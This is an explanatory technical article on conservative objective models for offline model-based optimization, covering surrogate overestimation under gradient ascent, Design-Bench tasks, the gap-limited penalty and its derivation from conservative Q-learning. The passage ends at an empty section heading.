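# Conservative objective models: training a surrogate to lower its predictions where gradient ascent leads

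## Why do designs optimised on a learned model turn out badly?

Offline model-based optimization searches for a better design using only records of designs already tested. The design may be a protein sequence, a robot's body, a chemical formula or the weights of a neural network. Each design has a true score, such as how brightly the protein glows or how fast the robot runs, and measuring it can take weeks in a laboratory or require building a machine. Engineers often have thousands of old measurements and want to use them to find a better design before taking new measurements.

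*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced conservative objective models in response to a failure of the most obvious method, which is to train a neural network to predict scores and then search for the design with the highest prediction. The design found this way is often poor despite its high predicted score.

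An unknown function f gives each design x its true score y = f(x), and a dataset holds N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). The task is to find an x that makes f(x) as large as possible, without evaluating f at any new point. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, describe this as active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next measurement, with zero rounds. An online method can be optimistic about odd designs, because when one scores badly, the measurement goes into the dataset and corrects the model. An offline method gets no such correction.

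The obvious method starts by fitting a surrogate f̂, usually a neural network, to minimise the mean squared error over the dataset:

(1/N) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The second step freezes the network's weights and adjusts its input. Starting from a good design in the dataset, one repeats

x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇f̂(x(t))

for T steps. The gradient ∇f̂ points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest as the design changes, η sets the size of the step, and x(T) is the proposal. This is plain gradient ascent. DNA and protein letters have no gradient, so for those tasks researchers represent each position by continuous log-probabilities over the possible letters and climb in that space.

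Optimising on a learned model can find a better design than any in the dataset. In *Designs from data*, a plain-language account by two of the method's inventors, Kumar and Geng (2021) show this with a toy problem whose score is −a² − b², which is highest at (0, 0). Suppose some data points have a good a and others have a good b, but none has both. A surrogate that learns the two contributions separately will lead the search to the combination, which nobody has measured. They add that no improvement would have been possible if all the data had lain along a thin line parallel to one axis. So a better design usually requires leaving the data, but the surrogate is only reliable near it.

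### How the search finds the surrogate's errors

Good designs are rare among all possible inputs. For several tasks in *Design-Bench*, the field's usual set of test problems, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) drew 3,200 designs uniformly at random and compared their scores with those in the datasets. The random designs scored lower in every case. Valid designs seem to occupy something like a thin sheet in a space of dozens or thousands of dimensions, and nearly all the remaining volume holds designs that do not work.

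The regression loss sums only over the dataset, so two networks with identical losses can disagree widely about a design far from every data point. Similarly, when the data lie on a thin sheet, they constrain the surrogate's slope along the sheet, but its slope at right angles to the sheet depends largely on initialisation and architecture. Gradient ascent follows both components of the slope, so it can leave the sheet within a few steps.

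Maximising a surrogate favours designs whose scores it predicts too high. Its prediction is f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x), where f is the true score and e is the error, so a design can have the largest f̂ partly because its e is large. Suppose a thousand candidate designs all have a true score of 0, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate is unbiased, but its highest prediction will be about 3.2 on average, all of it error. Researchers call this excess of prediction over true score overestimation. Gradient ascent searches far more aggressively than a draw of a thousand, so it can find larger errors.

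During a long search, true scores collapse while the surrogate's predictions keep rising. Trabucco and colleagues recorded the true score at each step of plain gradient ascent, without giving the algorithm access to it, and found that it reached a good level after some number of steps and then degraded. Choosing that number in advance would require measuring true scores, which the offline setting rules out. On a benchmark task called Ant, where designs are robot shapes and scores of 0 and 1 mark the worst and best designs in the full dataset, the best design available for training scored 0.565. Trabucco and colleagues ran 200 ascent steps from each of the 128 best training designs, including that one, and the best of the 128 results averaged only 0.293.

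Plain gradient ascent does not always fail, though. On a DNA task in the same benchmark, it raised the best score from 0.439 in the training data to 0.977, and on a superconductor task from 0.400 to 0.518. How much a surrogate's errors harm the search depends on the problem, so anyone who claims a remedy is necessary should specify for which problems.

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimises it hard. Here the measure is the surrogate's prediction and the goal is the true score. Kim and colleagues call exploiting the surrogate's inaccuracies "objective hacking", their version of the better-known term "reward hacking".

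Overestimation harms the search when it varies from place to place and so puts bad designs above good ones. A surrogate that added 10 to every true score would still lead to the right design. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, that any surrogate which keeps all designs in their true order has the same maximum as f. To test whether prediction error matters in practice, they trained five kinds of surrogate, each with eight random seeds, and measured squared error on high-scoring designs held out of training. They then compared the ranking by error with the ranking by final design score. The rank correlation was 0.23 on a robot task called D'Kitty and −0.24 on the DNA task, so lower error hardly predicted better designs. A measure of how well each surrogate picked out the truly best designs correlated better with final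 score, at 0.64 and 0.52. Because the held-out designs were real and high-scoring, these results may not apply to the junk inputs that a runaway ascent reaches.

Theoretical results also support this. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review impossibility results by Balkanski, Singer and others for problem classes that are easy to learn with good average accuracy, and easy to optimise when f is known. One class consists of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. From any polynomial number of samples, no algorithm can guarantee a value appreciably closer than 1/2 to the minimum. Almost all inputs carry no information about the few features that determine where the optimum lies, so a model can be accurate nearly everywhere and still not help to find it. Qian and colleagues prove that for certain optimisers and function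 classes, accuracy along the path the optimiser takes is enough. The impossibility results rely on worst-case constructions, and optimising from a protein dataset may be easier.

### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The method for making one closely resembles plain gradient ascent, since both hold the network fixed and follow its gradient with respect to the input, but Trabucco and colleagues call the similarity superficial. Researchers have treated adversarial examples as inputs close to the data, and a common remedy is to make the network smoother, so that a tiny change in the input cannot change the output much.

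Requiring a model to be smooth makes sense when small changes to the input don't change the correct answer, as with changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat. But a design's true score can jump. In the D'Kitty task, changing only the angle at the base of the robot's front right leg can sharply reduce the score, and a surrogate forced to be smooth would get that wrong. The goals differ too, since an attacker wants to keep the input the same in every respect that matters, whereas a designer wants to move far enough from the data to improve on it. A designer may have a fair idea of a design's true score near the data, but nobody does after fifty or two hundred steps of gradient ascent.

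### The test problems and how papers score them

Testing any of this requires an oracle, a stand-in for the true score that researchers can consult once the search has ended. The 2021 paper tested conservative objective models on seven tasks, which use three kinds of oracle: a physics simulator, a lookup table of real measurements, and a separate model trained on more data than the method under test receives.

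| Task | What a design is | Input size | Full dataset | Used in training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | a chemical formula, as amounts of each element | 86 numbers | 21,263 | 17,010 | random forest |
| Ant | limb sizes, angles and positions of a four-legged robot | 60 numbers | 25,009 | 10,004 | simulator |
| D'Kitty | the same for another four-legged robot | 56 numbers | 25,009 | 10,004 | simulator |
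| Hopper controller | the weights of a network that steers a hopping robot | 5,126 numbers | 3,200 | 3,200 | simulator |
| GFP | a variant of green fluorescent protein | 237 positions, 20 amino acids | 56,086 | 5,000 | Transformer network |
| TF Bind 8 | a DNA sequence that should bind a given protein | 8 positions, 4 letters | 65,792 | 32,898 | lookup table |
| UTR | a DNA sequence that should raise a gene's expression | 50 positions, 4 letters | 280,000 | 140,000 | convolutional network |

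The superconductor score is the temperature below which the material superconducts. In the two robot-shape tasks, only the body changes. The controller is a fixed network trained beforehand to drive many body shapes. The learned oracles rank held-out designs much as the real measurements do, with rank correlations of about 0.92 for Superconductor, 0.86 for UTR and 0.85 for GFP, but they can be wrong about unusual designs.

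Trabucco and colleagues dropped the GFP and UTR tasks from the final version of Design-Bench because the results did not distinguish between the methods. On GFP, eight of the ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865. The final version keeps the other five tasks and adds a longer DNA task, a drug-discovery task and a search over neural network architectures.

In every task except Hopper, the training set leaves out the best designs. For TF Bind 8 and UTR the methods get only the lower-scoring half, for Superconductor the bottom 80 per cent, and for the two robot shapes the bottom 40 per cent. For GFP they get 5,000 proteins drawn from between the 50th and 60th percentiles of fluorescence. Withholding the best designs leaves room for a method to improve on its training data. It also helps the oracle, which was fitted to the full set or looks designs up in it, because it has information about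 better designs than any the method was given. But beating the best training design is a modest achievement on most of these tasks, since the benchmark's designers already had better ones.

Each method proposes 128 designs, which the oracle then scores. Papers report the highest of the 128 true scores (best-of-128, or the 100th percentile) and the middle one (the median, or 50th percentile), averaged over eight runs. Because raw scores range from below 1 for DNA binding to several hundred for the robots, they are put on a common scale:

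(y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

where the minimum and maximum come from the full dataset, hidden part included. A value above 1 therefore beats every known design.

Best-of-128 suits a laboratory that can build a batch of designs and keep the best one, which is how Trabucco and colleagues justify it. But a method can score well on this measure with one good design, even if the other 127 fail. On the Hopper task, plain gradient ascent had a best-of-128 score of 1.035, slightly above the best training design, but a median of 0.092. The median is therefore a better measure for detecting collapse.

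### What people tried before 2021

Most earlier work tried to keep the search near the data with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new samples resembling its training set. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS; Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) trains such a model on the known designs, samples from it, and retrains it with more weight on samples with high surrogate predictions and less on those far from the original data. Fannjiang and Listgarten's autofocused version (2020) also refits the surrogate in each round, giving more weight to data points that resemble the current designs. Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks (2019) learn the reverse map, from scores to designs, and use it to generate a design for a high score.

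All three depend on a generative model that is accurate in the tail of the data, where better designs lie, and Kumar and Geng consider this a demanding requirement. Results on the Hopper task, which has 5,126 dimensions, support their view. CbAS had a best-of-128 score of 0.141 and model inversion networks 0.424, while the best training design scored 1.0.

Other methods leave the search alone and try to make the surrogate more cautious. One approach is to train an ensemble of, say, five networks and climb their average or lowest prediction, hoping that networks that agree near the data will disagree away from it. On the Ant task, climbing the lowest of five predictions raised the best score among 128 designs from plain ascent's 0.293 to 0.479, but the training set already contained a design scoring 0.565. Five networks with the same architecture and data can all overestimate the same design,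 and then even the lowest prediction is too high. Fu and Levine's NEMO (2021) estimates uncertainty with a more elaborate statistical technique, but it requires training several models and sorting the scores into discrete bins. Conservative objective models need only one network and no generative model, because they train the surrogate with a penalty on high predictions at the points that gradient ascent reaches.

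## How is the model trained to lower its own predictions?

Conservative objective models and plain gradient ascent train a surrogate on the same dataset and then search it by gradient ascent, but they use different losses (the loss is the quantity that training minimises). At every training step, the conservative method runs a short gradient ascent on the current network, collects the designs where the ascent ends, and adjusts the weights to lower the network's predicted scores for them.

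### One training step

The training algorithm of Trabucco and colleagues repeats four operations:

1. Draw a batch of designs x(0) from the dataset, with their true scores y.
2. From each x(0), take T = 50 steps of gradient ascent, with step size η, on the current network. The weights stay fixed during the climb. The last point, x(T), is the ascent endpoint.
3. Compute the loss:

   L = ½ · mean[(f̂(x(0)) − y)²] + α · (mean[f̂(x(T))] − mean[f̂(x(0))])

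4. Change the weights by one small step that lowers L, and return to operation 1 with the updated network.

The algorithm recomputes the endpoints of gradient ascent after each weight update because the update moves them. If it used a fixed list of bad designs, the network could learn low predictions for those designs and keep its errors elsewhere.

The squared error in the loss is the usual regression term. The rest is the conservative penalty, weighted by α. Its endpoint term, α · mean[f̂(x(T))], grows when the network predicts high scores at the points where gradient ascent ends, so training pushes those predictions down.

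Trabucco and colleagues point out that the method resembles adversarial training, a defence for image classifiers that adds adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels. But an ascent endpoint has no known true score, so the endpoint term has no target value. It lowers the prediction equally strongly for a bad design that the surrogate overrates and a good design whose high prediction is accurate.

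The data term, −α · mean[f̂(x(0))], prevents the network from satisfying the penalty by lowering all its predictions together. The network could otherwise do this through its output bias, a constant added to every prediction. If the surrogate fit the data well and the loss had no data term, lowering the bias by c would add ½c² to the regression term and subtract αc from the endpoint term. Training would settle at c = α, making every prediction too low by α, including those at the data points. With the data term, lowering the bias reduces the average predictions at the endpoints and at the data points equally, so it does not change the penalty. The pairing of a term that lowers predictions with one that raises them comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning behaviour from recorded experience.

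If a network could set its prediction at every point independently, the data term would raise the prediction at each data point a little above the true score, to f̂ = y + α, where it balances the regression term. At an endpoint there is no measurement and so no regression term, and the prediction could fall without limit. A real network is more constrained because the same weights produce all its predictions, and a steep drop just beyond a data point tends to worsen the fit at the point itself. The repeated climbs also help limit the drop, because once the network predicts low scores in some region, gradient ascent stops leading there and the penalty acts elsewhere.

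The formula in the 2021 paper halves the squared error, as above, but the pseudo-code leaves out the ½. A given α therefore has half as much weight relative to the squared error in the pseudo-code. This makes little practical difference, because the algorithm adjusts α as it trains.

### How the gap limit sets α

If α is too small, the network still overestimates at the endpoints. If α is too large, the network predicts high scores at data points and low scores everywhere else, and the search cannot leave the data. *Conservative Objective Models*, the 2020 workshop paper by Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues that first described the method, compares such a network to a discriminator, a model that only distinguishes data points from other inputs.

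The right α depends on the task. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies the squared errors by 10,000 but the predictions by only 100, so with the same α, the term that lowers predictions would be a hundred times smaller relative to the squared errors. But α can't be tuned for each task in the offline setting.

Trabucco and colleagues instead fix the result that α should produce. They restate training as a constrained problem:

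minimise ½ · mean[(f̂(x(0)) − y)²], subject to mean[f̂(x(T))] − mean[f̂(x(0))] ≤ τ

The left side of the constraint is the gap, and τ is the gap limit. Each endpoint is reached by climbing from a data point in the batch, so the gap is the average amount by which 50 steps of ascent raise the prediction. Trabucco and colleagues rescale the scores to have standard deviation 1 and set τ = 0.5 for continuous tasks, so a climb may on average raise the prediction by up to half a standard deviation of the dataset's scores. For discrete tasks, which use DNA and protein sequences, they set τ = 2.0.

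A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Here α is the price. The algorithm alternates between a training step on the weights, which lowers the loss at the current α, and a step on α itself:

α ← max(0, α + 0.01 · (gap − τ))

The 0.01 is the multiplier's learning rate. If a batch on a continuous task has a gap of 1.2, it exceeds the limit of 0.5 by 0.7, so α rises by 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 and the next training step penalises the endpoints slightly more. If a later batch has a gap of 0.3, α falls by 0.002. When the gap stays below the limit for long enough, α reaches 0 and training becomes ordinary regression. So on a task where a plain surrogate already satisfies the limit, a conservative objective model ends up close to a plain one.

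The published code, Trabucco's *design baselines* (2020), instead updates α with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. α still moves in the same direction as under the rule above, but the size of the step depends much less on how far the gap is from the limit. The code's example command starts α at 0.1.

The limit on the gap can flatten even a correct surrogate. Suppose that inputs and scores both have standard deviation 1, the true score is f(x) = x, and the surrogate is f̂(x) = wx. Regression alone gives w = 1, which is exactly right. With η = 0.05, each ascent step moves the design by 0.05w, so 50 steps move it by 2.5w and raise the prediction by 2.5w². At w = 1 the gap is 2.5, five times the limit of 0.5, so α grows until w has fallen to about 0.45, where 2.5w² = 0.5. The limit removes more than half of the correct slope because the gap is only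 the rise in the prediction, whether or not the true score rises too.

The limit also applies to the average rise across starting designs. If climbs from one design in ten raise the prediction by 5, and climbs from the other nine hardly raise it, the average rise is 0.5 and the constraint holds. The surrogate could still greatly overestimate the designs reached from that tenth of the starting points.

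### Why only the endpoint?

The loss includes the prediction for the final design, f̂(x(T)), but not the predictions for the 49 designs between x(0) and x(T). The workshop version's formula has the same form. In the released example command, the only settings for gradient ascent are the step size, the number of steps (50 in both training and the final search) and an entropy coefficient, which is set to zero.

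Penalising the prediction at the endpoint of gradient ascent also restrains predictions along the path. If the steps are small enough, each one raises the prediction, so the endpoint has the highest prediction on the path. If training lowers the endpoint's prediction but leaves a peak earlier on the path, the next ascent from the same starting design tends to end at that peak, which is then penalised.

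This argument fails if the step size η is too large, because the climb can then jump over a peak and land somewhere with a low prediction. Trabucco and colleagues found that when η was too large, their climbs ended at inputs that did not maximise the prediction, and in the workshop version some endpoints had extremely low predictions. The gap would then look small, α would shrink, and the penalty would act on designs that a search would not reach. They therefore chose the largest η at which the climb still followed the gradient.

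The workshop paper writes the climb as a maximisation inside the training problem, with an extra term proportional to the squared distance between x(0) and x(T). The term has a plus sign, which would reward moving far from the data. A minus sign would give the intended result, because maximising a straight-line approximation to f̂ minus ‖x − x(0)‖²/(2η) gives x(0) + η∇f̂(x(0)), which is exactly one step of gradient ascent. The 2021 version drops the term and defines the endpoint by the climb alone. PRIME, a later variant for designing computer chips, uses a different kind of search to find the designs it penalises.

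### Do gradients flow back through the climb?

Changing the weights changes the model's prediction for the endpoint x(T), and it also moves x(T) by changing the gradient ascent path. An implementation can treat x(T) as a fixed input, which counts only the first effect, or differentiate through all 50 ascent steps, which counts both.

In the workshop version, Trabucco and colleagues count both, and state that they do not stop the gradient through the climb. The 2021 paper does not specify which method produced its results, and its proof treats the endpoints as fixed when it differentiates the loss. The original implementation in *design baselines* has a setting named lookahead_backprop, which appears to turn the gradient through the climb on or off, but the example command has no flag for it. Anyone reimplementing the method therefore has to choose whether to include that gradient.

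The one-input surrogate gives an idea of how much it matters whether the gradient flows through the climb. Its gap is Tηw². The derivative of the gap with respect to w is x(T) − x(0) = Tηw if the endpoint is held fixed, and 2Tηw if the gradient flows through the climb. But α adapts to keep the gap at τ, so the slope settles at 0.45 either way, with α at about 0.49 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. The results could differ more in a deep network, where letting the gradient flow through the climb means training can also lower the endpoint's prediction by redirecting the climb.

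### The settings and the reasons for them

Trabucco and colleagues used one set of values for all continuous tasks and one for all discrete tasks.

| Setting | Continuous tasks | Discrete tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two hidden layers of 2,048 units | the same | one architecture for every task |
| Passes through the dataset | 50 | 50 | the same for every task |
| Ascent steps T, in training and in search | 50 | 50 | the search goes no further than the penalised climbs |
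| Ascent step size η | 0.05√d | 2.0√d | the largest that still follows the gradient |
| Gap limit τ | 0.5 | 2.0 | replaces a separate α for each task |
| Learning rate for α | 0.01 | 0.01 | the same for every task |

Here d is the number of values that describe a design. The experiments also tested how sensitive the results are to τ and the number of search steps.

Two hidden layers of 2,048 units make a large network for datasets of this size. For the Ant task, the network has about 4.3 million weights and trains on 10,004 designs, so it can fit the data almost exactly. The paper describes hidden units with leaky ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and multiply negative ones by 0.3, and a learning rate of 0.001 for the weights. The released example command instead uses plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a learning rate of 0.0003.

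The tasks can share settings because the code normalises each input dimension and the scores, subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a gap limit of 0.5 would be huge for DNA binding and negligible for the robots.

The factor √d in the step size comes from the benchmark's implementation of plain gradient ascent. After normalisation, two random designs with d independent dimensions lie about √(2d) apart, so the step size grows in proportion to the typical distance between designs. It is about 0.39 for Ant, which has 60 dimensions, and about 3.6 for the Hopper controller, which has 5,126.

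The code converts discrete designs into log-probabilities. Each position in a DNA sequence starts as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the others. Because the logarithm of 0 is negative infinity, the code first mixes these numbers with equal probabilities for all four letters. A weight of 0.6 on the original numbers, for example, gives 0.7 for the letter present and 0.1 for each of the others. The code then takes logarithms and subtracts the first letter's value from the other three, leaving three numbers per position. With the letters in the order A, C, G, T, the letter A becomes (−1.95, −1.95, −1.95) and C becomes (1.95, 0, 0). An eight-letter sequence becomes a point in 24-dimensional space.

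After the search, the code restores the first letter's value as 0 and picks the letter with the highest value at each position. A small move in the continuous space usually changes no letters, because another letter's value must first exceed the current one's. This is probably why the step size is much larger on discrete tasks, and longer climbs need a larger gap limit, τ. Trabucco and colleagues justify τ = 2.0 only by reporting that it worked on all the discrete tasks they tried.

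### The final search

After training, the search algorithm starts from the best design in the dataset, climbs the surrogate for 50 steps with the same kind of update, and returns the last point. To produce the 128 designs that the benchmark requires, it starts from the most promising designs in the training set. *Conservative Objective Models For Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021 conference poster) describes this procedure, and the original code starts from the 128 training designs with the highest scores.

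The search takes 50 steps, the same number as the training climbs, because training penalises the surrogate's predictions on designs 50 steps from the data. A longer search would enter a region where training has not lowered the predictions. The fixed length also determines when to stop, which plain gradient ascent does not.

The workshop version instead ran its search for 500 steps, with a much tighter gap limit of 0.05 on every task, and used eight extra networks to choose which of the 500 designs to keep. The algorithm scored each design by the lowest of the eight predictions and returned the design with the highest score. Eight networks with the same architecture did not work well, because their predictions kept rising during the search and the algorithm usually returned the design from the last step.

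Trabucco and colleagues built eight networks of eight layers each. In each network, a different layer used tanh, which is bounded above and below, and the other layers used ReLU, which has no upper bound. They called this an empirical trick that still needed justification, and noted that even the conservative search eventually left the region of valid designs. The 2021 version stops after 50 steps, so it needs no extra networks.

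The search differs from the training climbs even when both take the same number of steps. The training climbs start from designs all over the dataset, while the search starts only from the best. On Ant, the 128 designs where the search starts are 1.3 per cent of the training set, so they contribute little to the average that the gap limit controls. The search also climbs the final network, whereas training lowered predictions at endpoints reached by climbing earlier versions of it. This second difference should be small if the network has nearly stopped changing.

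The original implementation departs further from the description. Its script scores the candidate designs at intervals during training and runs no separate search afterwards. The candidates therefore move while the network is still changing, and training can lower the predictions for designs further along their path. However, the example command has a separate setting for the number of search steps, 50, which fits the published algorithm.

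### What the extra training costs

For each batch, a plain surrogate needs one forward pass through the network to compute the predictions and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A conservative objective model needs 50 such pairs for the gradient ascent, one for the data points and one for the endpoints of the ascent, or 52 in all. Training therefore takes roughly 50 times as much computation for the same number of batches.

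On the Hopper task, the example command sets aside 500 of the 3,200 designs for validation and trains on the rest in batches of 128. Each pass through the data has about 21 batches, so 50 passes take about 1,050 training steps. Each training step includes 50 steps of gradient ascent, which makes more than 50,000 ascent steps in total on a network of about 15 million weights. If gradients flow back through the ascent, the computer must also keep the intermediate results of all 50 steps in memory and differentiate through them, which at least doubles the computation.

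Training an ensemble of five plain networks, by comparison, takes five times as much computing time as training one. The final search takes slightly less computing time than in the plain baseline, with 50 steps instead of 200. The only extra resource a conservative objective model needs is computing time.

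## What does the method take from conservative Q-learning?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, to choose actions that earn reward over time. The agent's state is its current situation, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a log of states, actions and rewards from some other policy, and it can't try actions to see what happens.

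Q-learning methods fit each Q-value to a Bellman target, which is the recorded reward plus γ times the current Q-value of the agent's own next action. If the log has no example of that next action, its Q-value is a guess. The policy favors actions with high Q-values, so it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, much as gradient ascent on a surrogate leads to inputs whose predictions are too high. The overestimate then enters the target for the preceding state, and the error spreads.

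Earlier methods mostly kept the agent's policy close to the policy that produced the log. Most needed a separate model of that policy, just as earlier design methods needed a generative model of valid designs. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) left the policy unconstrained and changed how the Q-values are trained. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

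### The objective

For a single state, CQL minimises

α · (Σₐ μ(a)Q(a) − Σₐ π(a)Q(a)) + ½ Σₐ π(a)(Q(a) − B(a))²

Here π(a) is the frequency of action a in the log for that state, and B(a) is its Bellman target. The loss lowers Q-values for actions drawn from the distribution μ, raises them for actions drawn from π, and keeps them close to the Bellman targets.

To make μ favour the actions that the current Q-values overrate, Kumar and colleagues choose the μ that maximizes the penalty plus a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution is μ(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)), so the penalty pushes down more on actions with higher Q-values, and μ changes as the Q-values change.

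The gap limit also comes from CQL. Kumar and colleagues set a limit τ on the gap between the two averages and adjust α automatically to stay within it. They used τ = 10 for simulated walking and running robots, and τ = 5 for a robot hand and a robot arm in a kitchen. This version beat a fixed α of 5 on the walking and running tasks, and by a wide margin on maze tasks.

### Which Q-values fall and which rise

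If every state-action pair has its own freely adjustable Q-value, as in a table, one can solve for the minimum exactly. The part of the loss that involves one action is

α(μ − π)Q + ½π(Q − B)²

Its derivative with respect to Q is α(μ − π) + π(Q − B). Setting this to zero gives

Q = B − α(μ/π − 1)

An action's Q-value falls below its target if μ chooses it more often than the log does, and rises above it if μ chooses it less often. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, go ahead or turn right, and α = 1:

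| Action | Share in the log, π | Share under μ | Bellman target | Change | Resulting Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | +0.67 | 5.67 |
| ahead | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

Turning right had the highest target and ends up with the lowest Q-value. If the action is really worth 3, its target of 8 was an overestimate and the penalty has prevented a mistake. If it is really worth 8, the penalty has steered the agent away from its best action. The size of the change depends only on how often μ chooses the action and how often it appears in the log, not on its true value.

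The changes average to zero when weighted by the log's frequencies (0.6 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 4 = 0) and to −1.87 when weighted by μ. So the penalty raises the Q-values of recorded actions relative to those of the actions the agent would choose. Kumar and colleagues checked this with neural networks by comparing the Q-value of each recorded action with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. On a log from an expert hopping robot, BEAR, an earlier method that constrains the policy, gave higher values to the random actions. The difference grew during training, and the agent's performance eventually deteriorated, much as results collapse when a search on a surrogate runs too long. Under CQL, the recorded actions generally kept the higher values and performance did not deteriorate.

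Without the data term, −α Σₐ π(a)Q(a), the solution would be Q = B − αμ/π, which puts every action that μ can choose below its target. On three hopping-robot logs, this version underestimated the agent's true return by between 23 and 157, and the full method by between 7 and 43. Kumar and colleagues prove that the term must use the log's own action frequencies, because with any other distribution the method could overestimate the value of some policy.

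### Treating a design as an action

A design problem is a reinforcement learning problem with one state and one step. The agent picks a design, receives its true score as the reward, and stops. With no next state, the Bellman target is just the measured score y.

| Conservative Q-learning | Conservative objective model |
|---|---|
| state | a single fixed state, which drops out |
| action a | design x |
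| Q-value | surrogate's prediction f̂(x) |
| Bellman target B | measured score y |
| the log's action frequencies, π | the dataset's designs, D |
| actions favoured by the current Q-values, μ | ascent endpoints |
| budget τ | gap limit τ |

Trabucco and colleagues credit CQL for their objective and reuse part of its theory to argue that the surrogate's average prediction at the endpoints is a lower bound on the true average. In that proof, they treat the starting design as the state and the endpoint of its gradient ascent as the action. The version with only one state is simpler and leads to the same loss.

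Let D(x) be the share of the dataset at design x, and μ(x) the share of ascent endpoints there. If each design has its own free prediction and the endpoints stay fixed, the same derivation gives

f̂(x) = y − α(μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

If the dataset has 100 different designs, D(x) is 0.01 for each. With α = 0.5 and one climb from each design, a design where five climbs end has μ(x) = 0.05, so its prediction is 0.5 × (0.05/0.01 − 1) = 2 below its measured score. The prediction equals the measured score for a design where one climb ends, and is 0.5 above it for a design where none ends.

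With continuous designs, gradient ascent almost never ends exactly on another data point. The formula therefore raises the predictions for nearly all designs in the dataset by the same amount, α, which leaves their order unchanged. Nearly all the designs whose predictions the penalty lowers are outside the dataset.

### What happens at a design that nobody has measured?

For an unmeasured design, D(x) = 0, so the formula divides by zero, and a prediction that can change independently of the others can fall without limit. If one of 100 gradient ascent runs ends at that design and α = 0.5, lowering its prediction by 1 reduces the loss by 0.005, however low the prediction already is.

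Kumar and colleagues avoid this by assuming, for simplicity, that the log contains every action in every recorded state. That may be reasonable for a game with a few buttons and a large log, but a dataset of 10,004 robot shapes, each described by 60 continuous numbers, can't contain every possible shape.

The gap limit eventually stops the predictions from falling, because α shrinks to zero if the gap stays below τ. But the limit only caps the average endpoint prediction. If the scores have mean 0 and τ = 0.5, averages of 0.4 and −500 both satisfy it. The final predictions depend on how quickly they fell while α was positive.

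In a real network, the shared weights also limit how far the endpoints' predictions can fall, and the limit depends on the network. In the earlier one-input example, the true score was f(x) = x and the surrogate was f̂(x) = wx. The gap limit reduced w from 1 to about 0.45, with α at about 0.49. For a known design at x = 2, where the true score is 2, the free-value formula predicts 2.49 and the one-weight surrogate predicts 0.9. The table-like model puts all the penalty on the endpoints, but the straight line can lower their predictions only by also lowering its predictions for good known designs.

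A designer needs a conservative objective model to rank new designs, but the calculation that explains CQL is little help in understanding that ranking. The ranking depends on which predictions change together when the network's weights change.

### What a one-step problem leaves out

Conservative objective models differ most from conservative Q-learning (CQL) in their training targets. A Q-value's target contains another Q-value, so errors can build on each other. Kumar and colleagues tried a common remedy, which is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest estimate. On one hopping-robot log, the lowest of two networks overestimated the agent's return by about 3.7 million, and the lowest of 20 still overestimated it by about 24,000. CQL underestimated it by 43. A surrogate's targets are measurements, so a wrong prediction at an unmeasured design never becomes the target for another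 design.

In conservative Q-learning (CQL), the penalty builds up from state to state, as errors do. In CQL's solution, the value of a state falls by its own penalty plus the discounted penalties of all the states that follow. If the average penalty is 0.1 in every state and γ = 0.99, the value ends up too low by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. In a one-step problem it would be too low by only 0.1. Because errors build up in reinforcement learning, the case for a penalty is stronger there, but an excessive penalty also does more harm.

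A cautious agent also has more room to improve in reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues show that, when each value can be set freely, CQL maximises the return estimated from the log, minus a penalty for departing from the log's actions. The penalty is infinite for an action not in the log. An agent that uses only recorded actions can still outperform every recorded run, because it can join the good start of one run to the good finish of another. Their maze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, require this. On one medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2 and the five other methods in the comparison all scored 0.

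A one-step design problem has no runs to join, so the same result only shifts probability among designs already in the dataset, and the designer knows which of those is best. A conservative objective model can find a better design only where its network generalises correctly from the data, as when it combines a good a with a good b in Kumar and Geng's toy problem. The theory behind CQL's safety gives no reason to expect the network to generalise this way.

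The two methods also look for overestimated inputs differently. For continuous actions, CQL estimates its soft maximum from 10 random actions and 10 actions from the current policy in each state. On a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, these estimates became noisy, and a variant that relied on the previous policy trained more stably. The continuous designs in the benchmark have 56 to 5,126 dimensions, so 10 random draws would be unlikely to land near a peak of the surrogate. Conservative objective models use gradient ascent, which can find a nearby peak by following the slope.

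Using gradient ascent also removes the need for a separate policy network. Kumar and colleagues had to train theirs slowly, at a learning rate of 0.00003 compared with 0.0001 or more for the Q-values, because their guarantee assumes that the policy changes only a little between updates. Trabucco and colleagues instead recompute the endpoints of gradient ascent from the current surrogate at every step. But gradient ascent from data points reaches only nearby inputs, while CQL's random actions spread its penalty over the whole range of actions, so a conservative objective model does not directly reduce overestimation further from the data.

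### When the penalty is too strong

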